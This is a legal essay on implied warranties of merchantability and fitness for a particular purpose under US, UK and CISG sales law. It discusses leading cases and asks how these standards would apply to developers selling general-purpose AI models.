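# What fitness for purpose should mean for general-purpose AI systems

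## What the law of sale promises a buyer about quality

Fitness for purpose is a standard in the law of sale. When a buyer depends on a seller to supply goods that will do a certain job, many legal systems treat the seller as having promised that the goods will do it, even if the seller never said so. Sellers make some promises about quality in words, and the law adds others, such as this one, to the contract. English judges developed these implied promises in the early nineteenth century, in disputes over bags of silk, a saddle and the copper on a ship's hull. Businesses that buy artificial intelligence today are in much the same position as those buyers, because they need it to do a job and cannot see inside it.

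*The Unnecessary Implied Warranty of Fitness for a Particular Purpose* (Brain, 2020) builds an example on Thorman v. Polytemp, a 1965 New York case. A dry cleaner told a heating company that it wanted to heat its shop with spare steam from its cleaning equipment. The company inspected the steam system, did some calculations and recommended a heater. In Brain's version, the heater needed more steam than the equipment could produce.

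If the company had told the cleaner that the existing boiler would run the heater, it would have given an express warranty, a promise about goods that arises from the seller's own statements. American states take their sales law from a model statute, the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC). Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-313*, which follows the UCC's wording, a seller can create an express warranty by stating a fact or making a promise about the goods, by describing them, or by showing a sample or model (here, a specimen of the goods). The statement must become "part of the basis of the bargain", and courts disagree about what that means. Brain cites a federal appeals court that read the phrase as essentially requiring reliance, and a Virginia decision that found no such requirement. The seller need not use the word "warrant" or intend to give a warranty (Kansas Office of Revisor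 of Statutes, 1965), but mere opinion or praise, which lawyers call puffery, does not create one.

Suppose instead that nobody had mentioned steam and the heater leaked from the first day. The cleaner could then rely on the implied warranty of merchantability. An implied warranty is a promise that the law adds to a sale unless the parties validly exclude it, and this one binds merchants who deal in goods of the kind sold. Under the statute, reprinted in H2O's *UCC 2-314, -315 and -714 Implied Warranties, Remedy for Breach of Warranty*, the goods must, among other things, be fit for the ordinary purposes of such goods and pass without objection in the trade under the contract description, so the required quality depends on the trade's standards. In the official comments, printed with the D.C. Council (1963) enactment, the drafters explain that "fair average" quality is around the middle of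 the range that a trade sells under a given name. They also call the price "an excellent index" of the seller's obligation when the intended quality is in doubt.

The heater in Thorman may have been a good heater for another shop, so the cleaner needed the warranty of fitness for a particular purpose in section 2-315. This warranty arises when the seller has reason to know both the buyer's purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgment to choose suitable goods. The court thought the facts established both the warranty and its breach, but the cleaner lost because the contract contained a clause excluding implied warranties.

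### The British and international versions

In the United Kingdom, section 14 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979* covers the same ground for anyone selling in the course of a business. Goods must be of satisfactory quality, a term that has replaced "merchantable". They meet this standard if a reasonable person would regard them as satisfactory, given the description, the price if relevant, and the other circumstances. Quality can include safety, durability and fitness for "all the purposes" for which such goods are commonly supplied. The seller is not liable for a defect specifically drawn to the buyer's attention before the contract. A separate subsection covers particular purposes. British lawyers call these requirements implied terms. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland they are conditions, so a breach normally lets the buyer reject the goods. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains separate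 versions for consumers.

Many cross-border sales between businesses fall under the 1980 UN sales convention (CISG), which uses a single idea, conformity, in place of the various warranties. According to the case digest by UNCITRAL (2016), the UN's trade law commission, Article 35 requires goods to match the contract in quantity, quality and description. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the goods must also suit their ordinary purposes, suit any particular purpose made known to the seller, and have the qualities of any sample or model the seller showed the buyer.

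Public statements can matter under this regime even when they are not in the contract. The CISG Advisory Council's *Standards and Conformity of the Goods under Article 35 CISG* (2018), an opinion by a group of sales-law scholars, gives the example of a seller who commits in a press release to meeting a standard. That commitment creates a reasonable expectation, which a court may weigh along with the price and the parties' expertise when deciding what the goods had to achieve. The relevant standards are those in force when the parties made the contract.

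### When the fitness promise arises

The buyer must make the purpose known to the seller, though not necessarily in words. The British Act and the CISG both accept a purpose made known by implication. The UCC goes further. According to the drafters' comment in the D.C. Council text, the buyer need not prove that the seller actually knew the purpose, if the circumstances gave the seller reason to realise it. In one of UNCITRAL's cases, the court found it "crystal clear" that a buyer wanted some large and expensive globes as long-term advertising furniture for its offices, so the globes had to last at least three years. Another buyer's claim failed because it had revealed the purpose only to a travelling sales representative. In a third case, a seller of heavy oil was not liable when the oil caused problems in the buyer's special pumps, because the seller did not know about the pumps and had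 no duty to ask.

The buyer must also rely on the seller's skill or judgment in choosing or making the goods. In the view of the UCC's drafters, a buyer who insists on a particular brand is not relying on the seller and so gets no fitness warranty. But a brand name alone does not rule out reliance, because the seller may have recommended the branded article as adequate for the job. Under the harsher British Act of 1893, a buyer who ordered a specified article by its trade name got no promise of fitness for a particular purpose.

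Under the British Act and the CISG, the reliance must also be reasonable. Courts applying the CISG have refused claims by an experienced importer of the goods and by a buyer who knew at least as much about them as the seller did. Section 2-315 doesn't require reasonable reliance, but it does require that the seller have reason to know of the reliance, which probably excludes some of the same buyers. An American buyer must present evidence of actual reliance, whereas a British seller can escape liability by proving there was none.

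### A strict duty and a moderate standard

Once the promise has arisen, the seller's care is no defence. The standard illustration is Frost v Aylesbury Dairy, which reached the English Court of Appeal in 1905. *Dairyman Held Responsible for Typhoid Germs in Milk* (1905), a contemporary report of the trial, describes how a woman in Ealing, a London suburb, drank milk from one of the city's largest dairy companies and died of typhoid. Her husband sued and proved that part of the company's supply came from a farm where there had been a case of typhoid. There was also evidence that the company supplied the milk in 12 of the suburb's 21 cases that summer. The company showed that it took elaborate precautions, but the jury still awarded the husband his expenses, about $530.

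Hedley (1996), in *Fitness for the buyer's peculiar purpose*, draws out the slightly odd structure of the rule. The goods need only be reasonably fit, which is well short of perfect, but the seller has an absolute duty to reach that level. Milk carrying typhoid falls below any reasonable level, so it made no difference how carefully the dairy had worked. (The word "reasonably" appears in the British Act and in the American draft of 1903. It is missing from section 2-315, where the goods must simply be "fit".)

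The UCC's drafters still accept evidence of a seller's precautions for one purpose, to help decide whether the goods were defective in the first place. Such evidence could matter a good deal in a case like Frost, where one expert called the proof that the milk was to blame far from conclusive.

The seller's strict liability also has a limit. In *James Slater and Hamish Slater (A Firm) and Others v Finning Ltd* (1996), the House of Lords found for the seller of replacement camshafts that kept failing in one fishing boat, although the same model worked in hundreds of other engines. Hedley reads the case as implicitly allowing something close to a defence for sellers who could not have foreseen a peculiarity in the buyer's circumstances.

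### Is the fitness warranty just an express warranty?

Brain would abolish section 2-315 and argues the case by comparing two sales of the same watch at a dive shop. In the first, the shopkeeper recommends the watch and mentions that it stays watertight to 200 feet, and the diver replies that this is just what she needs. In the second, the diver asks for a watch that is watertight to 200 feet, and the shopkeeper hands it to her, saying "It's what I use." American law finds an express warranty in the first sale but only an implied one in the second. Brain calls this distinction nonsense because both conversations end in the same bargain, and the shopkeeper adopts the diver's requirement as a promise by handing over the watch.

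Brain's view has some historical support. In Jones v Bright (1829), usually treated as the origin of the fitness warranty, an acquaintance told a copper manufacturer that Jones wanted copper to sheathe a ship. The manufacturer answered, "we will supply him well." The copper lasted four months instead of the usual four to five years, and the jury blamed an intrinsic defect whose cause nobody could establish. Jones won. Three of the four judges found an express warranty in the manufacturer's reply, and the fourth thought it unnecessary to decide the point.

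The argument is strongest when the buyer names a measurable property. If a buyer asks for a watch rated to two hundred feet, the seller can agree to that figure with a nod. But when a buyer asks for "copper for sheathing a vessel", someone still has to decide how well the copper must do the job. One of the judges in Jones measured the failure against the usual life of such copper, which looks more like an outside standard than a term the parties stated.

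Brain's buyers would also have difficulty showing an express warranty under section 2-313, because a seller's opinion or commendation does not create one. A modern seller would surely argue that "we will supply him well" is puffery. "It's what I use" describes only what the shopkeeper wears. None of this matters under section 2-315, because the diver's claim rests on reliance.

Brain argues that even when a buyer says nothing, conduct can communicate a promise, and that the law treats a promise inferred from conduct like a spoken one. That is reasonable, but a promise that a court infers from the circumstances is close to what "implied" already means. In Frost, the husband's lawyer pointed out that the dairy's advertisements guaranteed milk free of disease germs, so there was a basis for finding an express warranty. Yet the judge's direction, as reported, was that anyone who sold food injurious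 to health was liable, which did not depend on the advertisements. The husband's case looks just as strong without them. Brain's proposal would therefore have less effect on which buyers have a promise than on whether sellers can disclaim it, because a seller can disclaim an implied warranty far more easily than an express one.

### Ordinary and particular purposes

Brain also complains that American courts disagree about where a particular purpose begins. The drafters tried to settle this with the example of shoes. People generally use shoes for walking on ordinary ground, and merchantability covers that use. A seller who knows that a customer has chosen a pair for climbing mountains may also owe the fitness warranty. On this account, an ordinary purpose is a use that people customarily make of the goods, and a particular purpose is one peculiar to the buyer's business.

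Many disputes fall between the warranty of merchantability and the warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. In a 1990 case about trailers for hauling pulpwood, the Arkansas Supreme Court held that the two warranties merge when the buyer's purpose is also the usual one. A New Jersey federal court treated them as separate in 2014, in a case about a photography business whose printer malfunctioned in a setting prone to vibration. The court rejected the fitness claim because printing professional photographs was the printer's ordinary purpose. It also rejected the merchantability claim, because the evidence showed only that the printer did not work in those particular circumstances.

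British law has less of this difficulty because the fitness subsection applies whether or not the purpose is common. Lord Morris said "there is no magic in the word 'particular'" in *Henry Kendall and Sons v William Lillico and Sons Ltd*, a 1968 House of Lords case on poultry feed.

### What changes with a general-purpose AI model

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, and its developer sells it without fixing its uses in advance. One customer may use it to draft leases and another to repair payroll software. Developers run tests called evaluations to show what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of these tests that lets people compare models' scores. Developers publish the test results and the model's limits in a model report, also called a model card or system card, which accompanies the model.

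Merchantability assumes that people in a trade know what their goods are for, as they know that shoes are for walking on ordinary ground. For a general-purpose model, a court could define the ordinary purpose broadly, as producing useful text in answer to requests. Almost any working model would then pass, including one that gets every lease wrong. Or the court could count each common use separately, as the British phrase "all the purposes" suggests. A model that drafts well but calculates badly might then be unsatisfactory for every buyer, including those who only wanted it for drafting. Custom is a poor guide while customers are still finding out what the models can do. Price, which the drafters treated as an index of the quality promised, is also of little help, because a developer that charges by the amount of text processed charges the same rate for a lease as for a poem.

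## Poisoned groundnut meal: goods with more than one ordinary use

In the summer of 1960, a great many young turkeys in Britain died in what looked like an epidemic. The outbreaks were oddly patchy, and investigators soon traced them to the birds' feed. Compounders, the businesses that mix animal feed, commonly included up to about ten per cent groundnut extractions, the meal left after the oil is removed from the nuts. Some of that meal came from Brazil, where a mould had grown in the hot, wet season and produced a poison, aflatoxin, at up to five parts per million. One of the resulting lawsuits ended in the House of Lords as *Henry Kendall & Sons (A Firm) v William Lillico & Sons Ltd* (1968), where the judges had to decide what a seller owes when goods are suitable for one ordinary use but disastrous for another.

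Hardwick Game Farm, in Suffolk, kept about 2,000 breeding pheasants and reared their young much like chickens. In 1960 many of the young birds died and others grew up stunted. The farm sued SAPPA, the local association that had mixed the feed and sold it to the farm. SAPPA agreed to pay £3,000, then tried to recover the money from its own suppliers.

The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hardwick Game Farm v Suffolk Agricultural Poultry Producers Association* (1965), an earlier stage of the same litigation, records the quantities. In late March and early April 1960 an importer, Kendall, sold 750 metric tons of Brazilian meal to Grimsdale, a wholesaler. On 27 April Grimsdale agreed orally to sell SAPPA 30 tons. Kendall's meal made up 24 of those tons. The other six came from another importer's ship because SAPPA was running short. A second wholesaler, Lillico, bought 300 tons from Kendall and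 sold SAPPA 36 tons of Brazilian meal. All the consignments contained some of the poison.

None of these firms had reason to suspect it. Britain had imported groundnut meal from India for many years without known trouble, and Brazilian meal had been on the market only since 1959. But a seller's innocence was no defence, so each buyer could claim against the seller above it in the chain. The buyers relied on the promises of both merchantable quality and fitness for a particular purpose in the Sale of Goods Act 1893.

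### Why the meal was merchantable

Lord Reid took "merchantable" to mean commercially saleable. If only one quality of goods is sold under a familiar description, the seller must supply that quality, but if several are commonly sold under it, the seller need only supply the lowest.

Reid treated uses in the same way. legalguide.ie's collection of judgments, *Buyer's Remedies*, reprints a later case that quotes him. In his view, if people normally use goods of a general description for several purposes, goods fit for any one of those purposes are merchantable. A buyer who had a different one in mind "cannot complain", because the buyer could have told the seller or insisted on a narrower description.

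The use must still be an ordinary one for goods of that description. In an 1896 case, dates had sunk in the Thames and soaked up sewage. The court held that they were not merchantable as dates, even though they were still worth a good deal to vinegar distillers.

Groundnut meal was a harder case because its accepted uses changed between the sale and the trial. By the trial, the trade knew that the poison made the meal unsuitable for poultry. It also generally accepted that contaminated meal could go into cattle food if it made up no more than 5 per cent of the mix. Nobody knew either fact at the time of the sales.

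Reid reasoned that a court must consider some later knowledge, because a latent defect is by definition one that no reasonable examination could have found at the time. If the court ignored everything learned afterwards, it could never hold a seller responsible for such a defect. He thought it "very artificial" to consider the discovery of the poison but ignore the discovery that the meal was still usable for cattle.

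A director of British Oil and Cake Mills, by far the country's largest compounder, testified that the company tested Indian meal after buying it, destroyed very highly contaminated lots and put the rest into cattle food. It apparently never claimed against its suppliers, even over the lots it destroyed. Other buyers asked for rebates, got none and did not press the matter. Reid concluded that by the date of the trial the trade accepted meal under its ordinary name even when it was as contaminated as the Brazilian product.

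This leaves a problem of timing, because contaminated meal was virtually unsaleable for a while after the poison was discovered. Reid answered that if the cattle use had come to light immediately, no court could have ignored it. That is fair for the case he imagined, but a trial held during the unsaleable months would presumably have gone the other way, even though the meal and the contracts were the same.

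Most of the judges agreed that the meal was merchantable. Lord Pearce dissented on this point. He preferred a test set out by an Australian judge, Dixon J, in 1933, which asks whether a buyer who knew of the hidden defects would still take the goods "without abatement of the price". Pearce pointed out that a new carpet with a hole in it or a car with buckled wings will find a buyer if it is cheap enough, so finding a willing buyer proves little. He would also have assumed that the imaginary buyer knew about the poison but not about the later discovery concerning cattle. Such a buyer would hardly have paid full price in the summer of 1960.

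Lord Guest also preferred Dixon's test. The choice of test mattered less than it might have because, as Reid explained in 1970, tainted and untainted meal sold for the same price once all the facts were known.

### Why the sellers still lost

The sellers won on merchantable quality but lost the case because the meal was not fit for the buyers' purpose. The merchantability rule allowed a seller to deliver meal that suited any one ordinary use. But Kendall knew that Grimsdale would resell the meal to firms that made compound feed, including feed for poultry. Under the fitness rule, meal that was safe only for cattle was not good enough once the seller knew it would also go to poultry.

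British law lets a common purpose count as a particular one, which answers Kendall's obvious reply that everyone uses groundnut meal to make animal feed. Lord Morris's test in *Henry Kendall and Sons v William Lillico and Sons Ltd* was only whether the buyer had communicated the purpose with "reasonably sufficient precision", so the purpose need not be narrow. A broad purpose leaves the seller more choice about what to supply, since many kinds of meal will do for animal feed, but it also exposes the seller to a claim if the goods fail in a substantial part of the range of uses that purpose covers.

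The sellers also disputed that the buyers had relied on them. According to LawTeacher's *Hardwick Game Farm v Suffolk Agricultural*, Kendall and Grimsdale's membership of the same trade association was not enough to rebut reliance on the seller, though that membership and their use of the association's standard form suggest two experts trading as equals. The finding seems right because the product had barely a year's history on the British market, so a wholesaler had little experience of its own to go on. Grimsdale's sale note to SAPPA put responsibility for latent defects on the buyer, but this did not protect Grimsdale from liability.

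The Supreme Court of Ireland reached almost the opposite result in *James Elliott Construction Ltd v Irish Asphalt Ltd* (2014). A builder had bought about €25,000 of crushed stone and laid it beneath a youth centre in Dublin. The stone met a specification written for roads, though builders also used it under floors. It contained a form of pyrite that swells when damp, and the repairs cost the builder €1.55 million. A&L Goodbody's *Pyrite case referred to CJEU* explains that the court set aside the finding that the seller had broken the fitness condition but left the merchantability finding in place. The seller probably knew one of the builder's purposes in ordering the stone, but the court held that the condition does not arise until the buyer does something, expressly or by implication, to make a particular purpose known.

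The two cases may be consistent, since a court can infer communication from the parties' dealings. But the Irish decision makes it risky for a buyer to depend on a seller's general knowledge of its customers.

### Price and uses nobody has tried

Two years after Kendall, the House of Lords returned to goods with several uses in Brown v Craiks, the Scottish case in which Reid made his remark about prices. A firm of textile merchants had ordered rayon cloth to a detailed specification at 36.25 old pence a yard. They wanted it for dresses but did not say so. The manufacturer assumed it was for industrial use, wove it accordingly, and was "astounded" to learn otherwise some months into the deliveries. The weave was too irregular for dresses but suitable for bags.

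The buyers pointed out that dressmakers commonly used cloth of this kind, and that there was no evidence that anyone had put cloth of this exact specification to an industrial use. The Scottish appeal judges rejected the argument because they thought the test was what the cloth could reasonably do. Lord Guthrie observed that a test based on past uses could not apply to novel goods, and that if somebody finds a new use for existing goods and a market follows, the goods are saleable. Lord Migdale was willing to count a potential market as well as an established one. The House of Lords also found for the manufacturer, though more cautiously. Lord Reid relied on the manufacturer's good-faith assumption about the use and on the absence of any finding that other skilled manufacturers would have thought differently.

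Reid added a limit to his rule about the lowest quality. If the better quality sells for substantially more than the worse, and the buyer has paid a price appropriate to the better, the seller cannot deliver the worse and argue that it also sells under the contract description. This did not help the merchants, because the evidence about prices was too vague. The trial judge had found the contract price low for dress fabric and rather high for industrial cloth, which was worth around 30 pence.

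### Plastic pails in Kuwait

In 1973 Parliament defined merchantable quality for the first time. Goods had to be as fit as could reasonably be expected, given their description, price and other circumstances, for "the purpose or purposes" for which people commonly bought goods of that kind. The plural "purposes" gave buyers a new argument, which was tried in the Court of Appeal in *Aswan Engineering Establishment Company (M/S) v Lupdine Ltd* (1986).

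Lupdine sold a waterproofing compound to a construction company in Kuwait and shipped it in heavy-duty plastic pails, each holding about 25 kilograms. The pails were stacked five or six high inside shipping containers. In Kuwait, the containers stood on the quayside in full sun, the temperature inside rose to 70°C, and the pails collapsed. The construction company lost the whole consignment and won its claim against Lupdine, with agreed damages of nearly £119,000. Lupdine went into liquidation, and its liquidator pursued the manufacturer of the pails.

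The experts on both sides agreed on most of the facts. The pails were bound to fail at 60°C when stacked as they were, but would have survived at 52°C, or even at 70°C if wooden battens and vertical supports had carried the weight of each row. Similar pails had travelled to other parts of the world without mishap. The trial judge held that the pails had to be merchantable as heavy-duty pails suitable for export, and that they were, because they were very strong and "nearly able" to withstand the heat of the Gulf. He also found that Lupdine had not made the journey to Kuwait known to the manufacturer as a particular purpose.

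Counsel for the liquidator argued that "purposes" in the 1973 definition meant all the goods' common purposes, so pails unfit for export to a hot country were unmerchantable. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Sale and Supply of Goods* (1987), the decision confirmed that the definition had not changed the old rule and that goods did not have to be fit for all their normal purposes.

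*The Meaning of Merchantable Quality in Sales of Goods*, an article on the decision, describes the law since 1893 as a search for a compromise between two extremes. Requiring goods to suit every possible use would be too harsh on sellers, while requiring only that they suit one of those uses would be too hard on buyers. After Aswan, the compromise was much closer to the second extreme.

### Fitness for all common purposes

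The two commissions, which were reviewing the law of sale at the time, recommended reversing the rule. They argued that a buyer who hears nothing to the contrary should be able to expect goods to suit all the purposes for which such goods are commonly supplied. A seller who knows that the goods are unfit for one of those purposes can say so, or can describe the goods in a way that rules it out. In favour of the old rule, the commissions acknowledged that the House of Lords had considered the point twice and that a buyer with a purpose in mind could always mention it. Some of the commissioners had doubts, but they accepted the change.

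The new rule mostly changes who has to speak, by moving the risk of staying silent about an ordinary use from the buyer, who bore it under Reid's rule, to the seller. That seems better where the seller knows more about the goods, as sellers of manufactured products usually do. It is less clearly better for something like the groundnut meal, when neither side could have known of the defect.

The commissions also refused to base the test on what buyers expect. They feared that a seller could then excuse a defect by proving that goods of that type usually had it, so the legal standard would fall whenever manufacturing got worse. Their example was new cars, many of which arrived with minor faults.

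The government accepted the proposals in November 1988, subject to "minor clarifying amendments", according to Hansard's *Sale and Supply of Goods Report*. Parliament enacted them in 1994, and they apply to contracts made from 3 January 1995. The reform introduced the present standard of satisfactory quality, which includes fitness for all common purposes as one aspect. The listed aspects count only "in appropriate cases", so unfitness for one common purpose does not automatically put the seller in breach.

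The groundnut meal would probably fail this test, since feeding poultry was one of its common uses and nothing in the description excluded it. The pails might still pass, because although export was a common purpose, a court could reasonably say that stacking them six high in extreme heat was not.

### A model that codes well and adds badly

Suppose an accounting firm buys access to a general-purpose AI model and uses it to add up the figures on scanned expense forms. The model writes excellent software but often gets these totals wrong. Suppose also that a court applies the law of sale and that the contract contains no exclusions.

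Under the rule in Kendall, the developer wins on merchantability, because coding is an ordinary use of such models and one ordinary use is enough. If several grades of model commonly sell under the description "general-purpose AI model", the developer only has to match the lowest grade. Brown v Craiks would also help the developer, because the Scottish judges would count even a use that customers had only just begun to find. The firm's best argument would be Reid's limit about price. If models that can also add up scanned forms sell for substantially more, and the firm paid the higher price, the developer could not meet its obligation with the cheaper kind.

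Dixon's test is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI system because the result depends on who the imaginary buyer is. A software company that knew about the system's bad arithmetic might still pay full price, while an accounting firm would not. The market price settled the question in Kendall, but a price that mostly reflects demand from programmers is little evidence of how well the system handles scanned forms.

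Later knowledge could also favour the developer. Suppose that a year after the sale, users find that the model gets the totals right when connected to a calculator, which the firm did not know when the errors occurred. On Reid's reasoning, a court that considers the arithmetic problem should also consider this fix, whereas Pearce would have excluded it.

Under the 1994 reform, the question becomes whether developers commonly supply such models for reading and totalling scanned forms. If they do, the developer should have warned the firm or supplied a model that a reasonable person would consider satisfactory at that task. The defence that every model on the market makes these mistakes is close to the argument about new cars that the commissions wanted to rule out, although a court would still have to decide how many wrong totals a reasonable person would accept.

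The firm's claim for fitness depends on what it told the developer. If it described the expense forms to a salesperson and relied on the salesperson's recommendation, it has a good case. If it mentioned only "office administration", it still has an argument under Kendall, because a broad purpose can be a particular purpose and adding up figures is a substantial part of office work. If it signed up online without telling anyone its purpose, it would have to argue that the circumstances made that purpose known. Under the Irish court's approach, the developer's general awareness that some customers process forms would probably not be enough.

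## Mink food made to the buyer's recipe: shared reliance and unusual needs

The feed makers in Henry Kendall v Lillico relied on their suppliers to choose suitable groundnut meal. Other buyers bring expertise and rely on the seller for only part of the job. In *Hill (Christopher) Ltd v Ashington Piggeries Ltd* (1971), usually known as Ashington Piggeries, the buyer designed an animal feed and the seller made it. The House of Lords had to decide who was responsible when the feed killed the animals.

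The buyer was a company owned by a Mr Udall, who bred mink in Dorset and had a reputation as an expert on mink farming. In 1960 he wrote a formula for a fortified cereal food called "King Size" and asked Christopher Hill Ltd, a long-established feed compounder in Poole, to make it. Hill made 167 varieties of feed, mainly for poultry, pheasants, calves and pigs, but had no experience of mink. It agreed to supply ingredients of the best quality available, all of which it handled regularly.

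Deliveries began in May 1960. By the end of March 1961, about 100 farms had received the food without serious trouble. Then in July a young male mink developed a grossly swollen abdomen and died within a few days. Similar cases followed around the country, and all the sick animals had eaten King Size. Udall's company, Ashington Piggeries, lost thousands of mink to liver disease.

Hill sued for the price of the feed, and Ashington replied that the feed was worthless. At the trial Ashington first blamed an antioxidant, saying that Hill had changed the formula without its consent. After several days it dropped that theory and blamed the herring meal, which was the actual cause. The meal came from a Norwegian supplier, Norsildmel. The producer had preserved the herring with sodium nitrite, which produced a poison called DMNA. A single ship had brought 333½ tons of the meal to Poole, and 8½ tons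 of it caused all the harm. Hill sold 21 tons of the remainder to ordinary farms and put the rest into its other feeds. As far as anyone knew, none of the animals that ate it was harmed.

### Relying on the seller for part of the job

Hill argued that Udall was the mink expert and so could hardly have relied on a firm that knew nothing about mink. The trial judge rejected this in 1968, but the Court of Appeal accepted it the next year. According to Dawkins's *Commercial Law*, a note on the case in the Otago Law Review, the appeal judges thought the buyer had not left the food's suitability for mink to Hill's judgment. They also read the Sale of Goods Act 1893 as protecting only buyers whose seller was already in the business of supplying goods of the contract description. Hill had never sold mink food before, so Ashington got no promise of fitness. For a similar reason it got no promise of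 merchantable quality, though Hill conceded that the food was not merchantable.

The House of Lords restored the trial judge's decision. Lord Wilberforce pointed out that courts had long accepted partial reliance, in which a buyer relies on its own judgment for some matters and on the seller's for others. Ashington had relied on Udall for the formula and on Hill for the ingredients. The fault was in an ingredient, so Hill was liable. Dawkins thinks this fits the deal better than the Court of Appeal's view, and that seems right, because Hill chose the particular herring meal even though Udall had asked for herring meal in the formula.

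The Lords also rejected the argument that the fitness promise did not bind Hill because it was new to mink food. Lord Hodson and Viscount Dilhorne saw Hill's business as compounding animal feed, and King Size as one more compound made from familiar materials. Lord Wilberforce went further. *Christopher Hill Ltd v Ashington Piggeries Ltd*, a digest of the case, quotes him as saying that a seller deals in goods of a given description if it accepts orders for them in the way of business, even if it has never had such an order before. A business that agrees to make something new therefore cannot escape the fitness promise because it is inexperienced.

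Ashington lost one argument, that herring meal containing DMNA was not "herring meal" and so Hill had not delivered what the contract described. Most of the judges thought the contamination affected the meal's quality and not its identity, though Viscount Dilhorne disagreed.

### Why it mattered that the meal could harm other animals

DMNA was toxic to animals in general. NWTF's *Fitness for Purpose* (2012), a set of training notes, describes the contaminated herring meal as mildly toxic to some animals and seriously toxic to mink. The meal was therefore a bad ingredient for any feed, and Hill was responsible for the quality of the ingredients. Udall was responsible for knowing what mink can eat, so if DMNA had been poisonous only to mink, Hill could have said that it had supplied sound herring meal and that the mistake was to put herring meal in mink food.

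In practice this was a fine distinction. Animals on other farms had eaten some 325 tons from the same shipment with no known injury, and Lord Hodson warned that "toxic" was an emotive word and that much depended on it. The result also looks severe for Hill. Hill was liable for the dead mink because the meal could have done some harm to other animals, although the mink's unusual sensitivity turned a minor defect into a disaster. The alternative would have been harder to defend, since a seller could then supply substandard ingredients to any buyer with slightly unusual needs and blame the harm on those needs.

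### What the Norwegian supplier knew

Hill claimed in turn against Norsildmel. Hill had bought the meal for use in animal feed and had never mentioned mink, but the majority still held Norsildmel liable. Norsildmel had good reason, on the evidence, to know from its own experience that herring meal was fed to mink. Norwegian farmers had been doing this since at least 1957, one of Norsildmel's witnesses admitted knowing it, and letters from late 1960 discussed the meal's potential as mink food. Lord Guest saw no need for Hill to prove that British farmers did the same.

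As in Kendall, a broad purpose was enough. Viscount Dilhorne gave the example of a customer who asks a shop for animal food and need not list the animals. Lord Wilberforce accepted that "an ingredient in animal feed" was an even wider purpose than the one in Kendall, but he thought this fair to sellers because a wide purpose sets a less exacting requirement for the goods. Norsildmel's contract obliged Hill to take the meal with all its faults, but the Lords read the clause as only preventing Hill from rejecting the goods, so Hill could still recover damages.

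Lord Diplock dissented on this part of the case. The purposes Hill had made known covered many kinds of domestic animals and poultry, but not mink. Even if Norsildmel knew from other sources that some customers fed the meal to mink, that would not show whether Hill was relying on Norsildmel to choose meal that mink could eat. Diplock thought the knowledge had to come from the buyer. He acknowledged that the disagreement was partly one of policy. The law had been moving from "buyer beware" towards "seller beware" since 1893, and he would have taken it no further.

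Diplock's reading fits the wording of the 1893 Act better, since the Act required the buyer to make the purpose known in a way that showed reliance. The Supreme Court of Ireland took a similar view in a 2014 case about crushed stone. But the majority's conclusion seems right on the facts. Norsildmel was discussing its meal as a food for mink at about the time it sold the meal to Hill, so it should not have been surprised that some of the meal reached mink.

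### A tweed coat and three camshafts

The mink food in Ashington Piggeries would have been bad for any buyer, though it was worse for this one. Courts have treated buyers differently when the goods would have been fine for everyone else. In Griffiths v Peter Conway (1939), a woman ordered a Harris tweed coat made to her own instructions, and it gave her dermatitis. Neither she nor the seller had known that her skin was abnormally sensitive. She lost at trial and in the Court of Appeal, where Sir Wilfrid Greene asked how a seller could exercise skill in choosing something suitable for a particular person without knowing that person's essential characteristics.

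A few years earlier, a buyer with a very similar complaint had won *Richard Thorold Grant v Australian Knitting Mills Limited and Others*. He developed dermatitis from woollen underwear, and the defendants blamed his skin. The trial judge found that his skin was normal. He had regularly worn wool without trouble, and his doctors had tested him with cleaned wool to check that wool itself did not irritate him. The problem was therefore a chemical left in the garments, and the Privy Council held the seller liable on final appeal.

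The House of Lords followed Griffiths in Slater v Finning, the 1996 case about camshafts on a fishing boat. In 1985 the boat's owners had it lengthened and its Caterpillar engine uprated from 750 to 850 horsepower. The main bearings failed the next year, and Finning, which supplied Caterpillar parts, advised replacing the camshaft as well. Caterpillar had redesigned the camshaft and said the new version could replace the old one in all earlier engines of that type. The first new camshaft was badly worn after about 50 hours of running, and two more of the same design had failed by early 1987. The owners turned down a free overhaul, had a new engine installed and sued for about £662,500.

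The House of Lords recorded that the old engine eventually went to South Africa and into another boat. The dealer there overhauled it but apparently left the camshaft alone. It then ran for thousands of miles, on fishing trips lasting 54 days on average, without camshaft trouble. The trial judge, Lord Weir, concluded that excessive twisting vibration had made the camshafts fail, and that something outside the engine had set it off, though nobody ever discovered what. The owners did not recover their losses and had to pay Finning £82,826, including interest, for unpaid goods and services.

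*Ship Repairs and Fitness for Purpose*, a note in Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly, sets out the rule that emerged. The seller is not in breach if the failure arises from an abnormal feature of the buyer, or of the circumstances in which the buyer uses the goods, and nobody has told the seller about it. The rule applies whether or not the buyer knew of the abnormality, which is hard on buyers like the woman in Griffiths, who could not have disclosed a sensitivity she had yet to discover.

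### Did the judges invent a new defence?

Hedley thinks the result in Slater was fair but the judges were not honest about how they reached it. The owners had bought a camshaft for use in one particular boat, as Finning knew, and it did not work in that boat. Blaming the boat misses the point, because people buy camshafts to use them. Hedley also rejects the claim that the woman in Griffiths had not revealed her purpose, since she had made it clear that she wanted a coat to wear herself. Greene was right that the seller could not have known better, but under the Sale of Goods Act this is supposed to be irrelevant, as in Frost v Aylesbury Dairy. In Hedley's view, the Lords were "sneaking in" a defence of due diligence, which protects a seller who could not have known of the problem or prevented it.

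Hedley also supplies the best reply to this criticism. A court can ask which side should bear an extraordinary risk, and the natural answer is the side whose body or property gave rise to it. The typhoid came from the dairy's supply, so the dairy paid. If the customer's wife had had a fatal allergy to milk instead, the case would have been quite different, although the milk would have been just as unfit for her. The same approach explains Cammell Laird, a 1934 decision about a ship's propeller that proved unsuitable for reasons no one could explain. The seller lost because the court was sure that the problem lay in the propeller and not in the rest of the ship.

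On this account, "due diligence" is not quite the right name, because a true due diligence defence would have protected a seller as careful as the dairy. Finning escaped liability because the cause lay on the buyer's side. The seller's foresight still matters, since the exception covers only peculiarities that a reasonable seller would not anticipate. Hedley wants courts to apply that limit strictly, because buyers pay partly for the seller's knowledge of the more usual peculiarities. Hedley thinks it would be a pity, for example, if sellers of food or medicine could argue that their products need not be suitable for pregnant women.

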